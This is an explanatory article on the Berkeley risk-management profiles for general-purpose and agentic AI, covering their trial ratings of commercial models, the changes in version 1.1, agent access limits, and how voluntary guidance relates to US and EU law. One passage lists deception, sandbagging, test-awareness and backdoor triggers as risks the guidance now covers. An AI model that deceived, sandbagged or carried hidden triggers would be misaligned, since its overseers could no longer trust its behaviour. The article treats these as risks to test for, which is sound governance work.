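The team tried out its draft guidance on four models already on the market: OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems?* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2023) explains that the team used public information about each model to rate how far its developer had carried out each step. The ratings were high, medium or low, or "unclear" where the team found too little information. An appendix to version 1.0 gives the individual ratings and the reasons for them.

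Because the team relied on public information, the ratings partly measure how open a company is. A developer that spent 500 hours on red-teaming but published nothing about it would be rated "unclear", and could do worse than one that spent 50 hours and wrote a detailed report. The team acknowledged this limit. They also acknowledged that they applied the guidance from outside, after the models were finished, although it is meant for developers to use during development.

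There is also some circularity, because the team based parts of its guidance on what leading companies were already doing. The guidance uses the tests in GPT-4's system card as an example of how much effort red-teaming should take, so it would be surprising if GPT-4 did badly on red-teaming.

The test still showed that outsiders can apply the steps to a real model, and it illustrated each step in practice. It couldn't show whether the guidance prevents harm. Finding that out would require comparing developers that follow the guidance with similar ones that don't, and there are very few developers of this size.

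### What changed in version 1.1

Version 1.1 came out in January 2025. CITRIS's *Policy Lab helps craft new standards on AI risks, ethics* describes it as the first annual update. The nine basic steps hardly changed, and most of the new material covers particular risks and how to test for them.

The team expanded its guidance on manipulation and deception, sandbagging, and situational awareness, meaning a model's knowledge that it is an AI and of whether it is being tested. It added material on backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave and may be impossible to remove once they are in a model. The team also said more about job losses and protecting a model's weights from theft, and added recommendations from NIST's July 2024 profile for generative AI.

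Version 1.1 is also mostly about general-purpose AI "models", whereas version 1.0 was mostly about "systems". A system is a finished product, such as a chatbot, built on a model that many products may share. The change puts more focus on the few companies that train the models.

The team moved the test on existing models into a separate document that includes newer models, and added a short introductory guide. Separating the test makes sense because examples in this field go out of date quickly. Version 1.1 names GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the most advanced models, which was true in August 2024 but is far from true now. Barrett and colleagues expected this and tell readers to replace obsolete benchmarks with current ones.

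### The agentic AI profile

The initiative launched its profile for agentic AI in a webinar on 11 February 2026. According to Bay Area Science's *Introducing the Agentic AI Risk Management Profile* (2026), Deepika Raman, a researcher at the initiative, was to present the report, and Nada Madkour was to moderate a panel. The notice lists Madkour as a senior researcher, so she probably became director after that date.

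The scheduled panellists were Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI, Marta Bienkiewicz of the Cooperative AI Foundation, Benjamin Larsen of the World Economic Forum and Krystal Jackson of the initiative. They were to discuss how managing the risks of agents differs from managing the risks of general-purpose AI, and what it would take to build and use agents safely. According to Bay Area Science's notice, agents have a separate profile because they share many risks with other advanced AI, but their ability to act independently creates new ones. The notice doesn't list those new risks or the safeguards the profile recommends.

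Version 1.1 of the general-purpose profile gives some idea of where the team started. It already had a passage on agents, and it listed them among the topics for future versions. Barrett and colleagues described four features that make a system more agentic, drawing on a 2023 paper led by Chan:

- It works out for itself how to reach a goal.
- It affects the world directly, without a person in between.
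- It pursues a goal, such as making a profit.
- It plans over a long period.

Risk is harder to manage when an agent both acts directly and carries out long plans. Suppose a chatbot makes a mistake in 1% of its answers and an agent in 1% of its actions. The chatbot's user reads each answer and can ignore a bad one, but the agent takes 100 actions in a row without anyone checking them. If its mistakes are independent, it has about a 63% chance of making at least one, and a later action may build on that mistake.

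The safeguards for agents in version 1.1 mainly limit what an agent can access. A developer should consider giving a system only the access it needs, so that an agent planning a trip could look up flights but not pay for them. An agent with dangerous abilities should run in a sealed-off environment with limited internet access. Developers testing a model should also consider the tools that other companies are likely to connect to it, because a model that can only write text may look much safer than the same model with a web browser and a credit card.

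An agent that follows this advice is less useful, because people want agents to do things for them and this one has to ask before every payment. It may not be much safer either, if its owner gets used to clicking "yes".

### Voluntary guidance and the law

An obvious objection to both profiles is that a company can ignore them. The people who wrote the general-purpose profile largely agree. In their 2023 article, Barrett and colleagues pointed to the leadership crisis at OpenAI that autumn as a sign of how fragile voluntary promises are when they depend on a few executives. They called their own profile one small part of what was needed, and proposed three policies:

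- Develop further standards for general-purpose AI, including test procedures and criteria for unacceptable risk.
- Make those standards mandatory for developers.
- Give regulators enough power and money to enforce them.

Barrett had made similar recommendations at ANSI, with particular emphasis on testing before release. He wanted this to include models that anyone can download.

His slides also explain how voluntary guidance can end up in law. The EU started with a law that left many details to standards that didn't exist yet, while the United States started with practical guidance and little law behind it. Standards connect the two approaches, because a law that requires companies to follow good practice depends on a written description of that practice.

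Good practice is still immature, as Barrett's team admits. If a government makes today's tests mandatory, companies may keep running them long after they stop being useful. Barrett proposed keeping the main principles fixed, such as preventing substantial risks of severe harm, while continuing to update the methods. That seems right, but it makes enforcement harder, because a regulator can easily check whether a company ran a particular test, but not whether it did enough to prevent severe harm.

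In 2023 the team wanted Congress to strengthen President Biden's executive order on AI, which required developers of the most powerful models to report their red-team results. Instead, President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the month version 1.1 of the profile came out. The profile still describes the order's requirements, with a note that the team had finished its work before the order was revoked.

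California and New York have passed laws that go further. California's, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. From 1 January 2027, New York's will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million.

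These laws make companies' promises public but still let the companies write them. This is weaker than the common, mandatory standard the Berkeley team proposed.

The EU's AI Act is closer to it. When the team wrote in December 2023, several EU countries were trying to weaken or remove the rules for general-purpose models, but the final Act kept some of them. All providers of these models must keep technical documentation, among other duties. Those whose models pose "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. One sign of systemic risk is that a model took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations to train.

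A voluntary code of practice fills in the details. According to EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the code's safety and security chapter is for developers of models with systemic risk. The copyright chapter requires companies that sign to respect websites' machine-readable instructions about collecting data, for example, and to name a contact for copyright holders' complaints. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act, but they have to show their compliance another way.

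The debt-advice example shows how much remains voluntary. A few false messages to bank customers would probably not count as a critical safety incident under the California and New York laws, so whether the developer stopped the service would still depend mostly on its own rules, its contract with the bank and ordinary consumer law.
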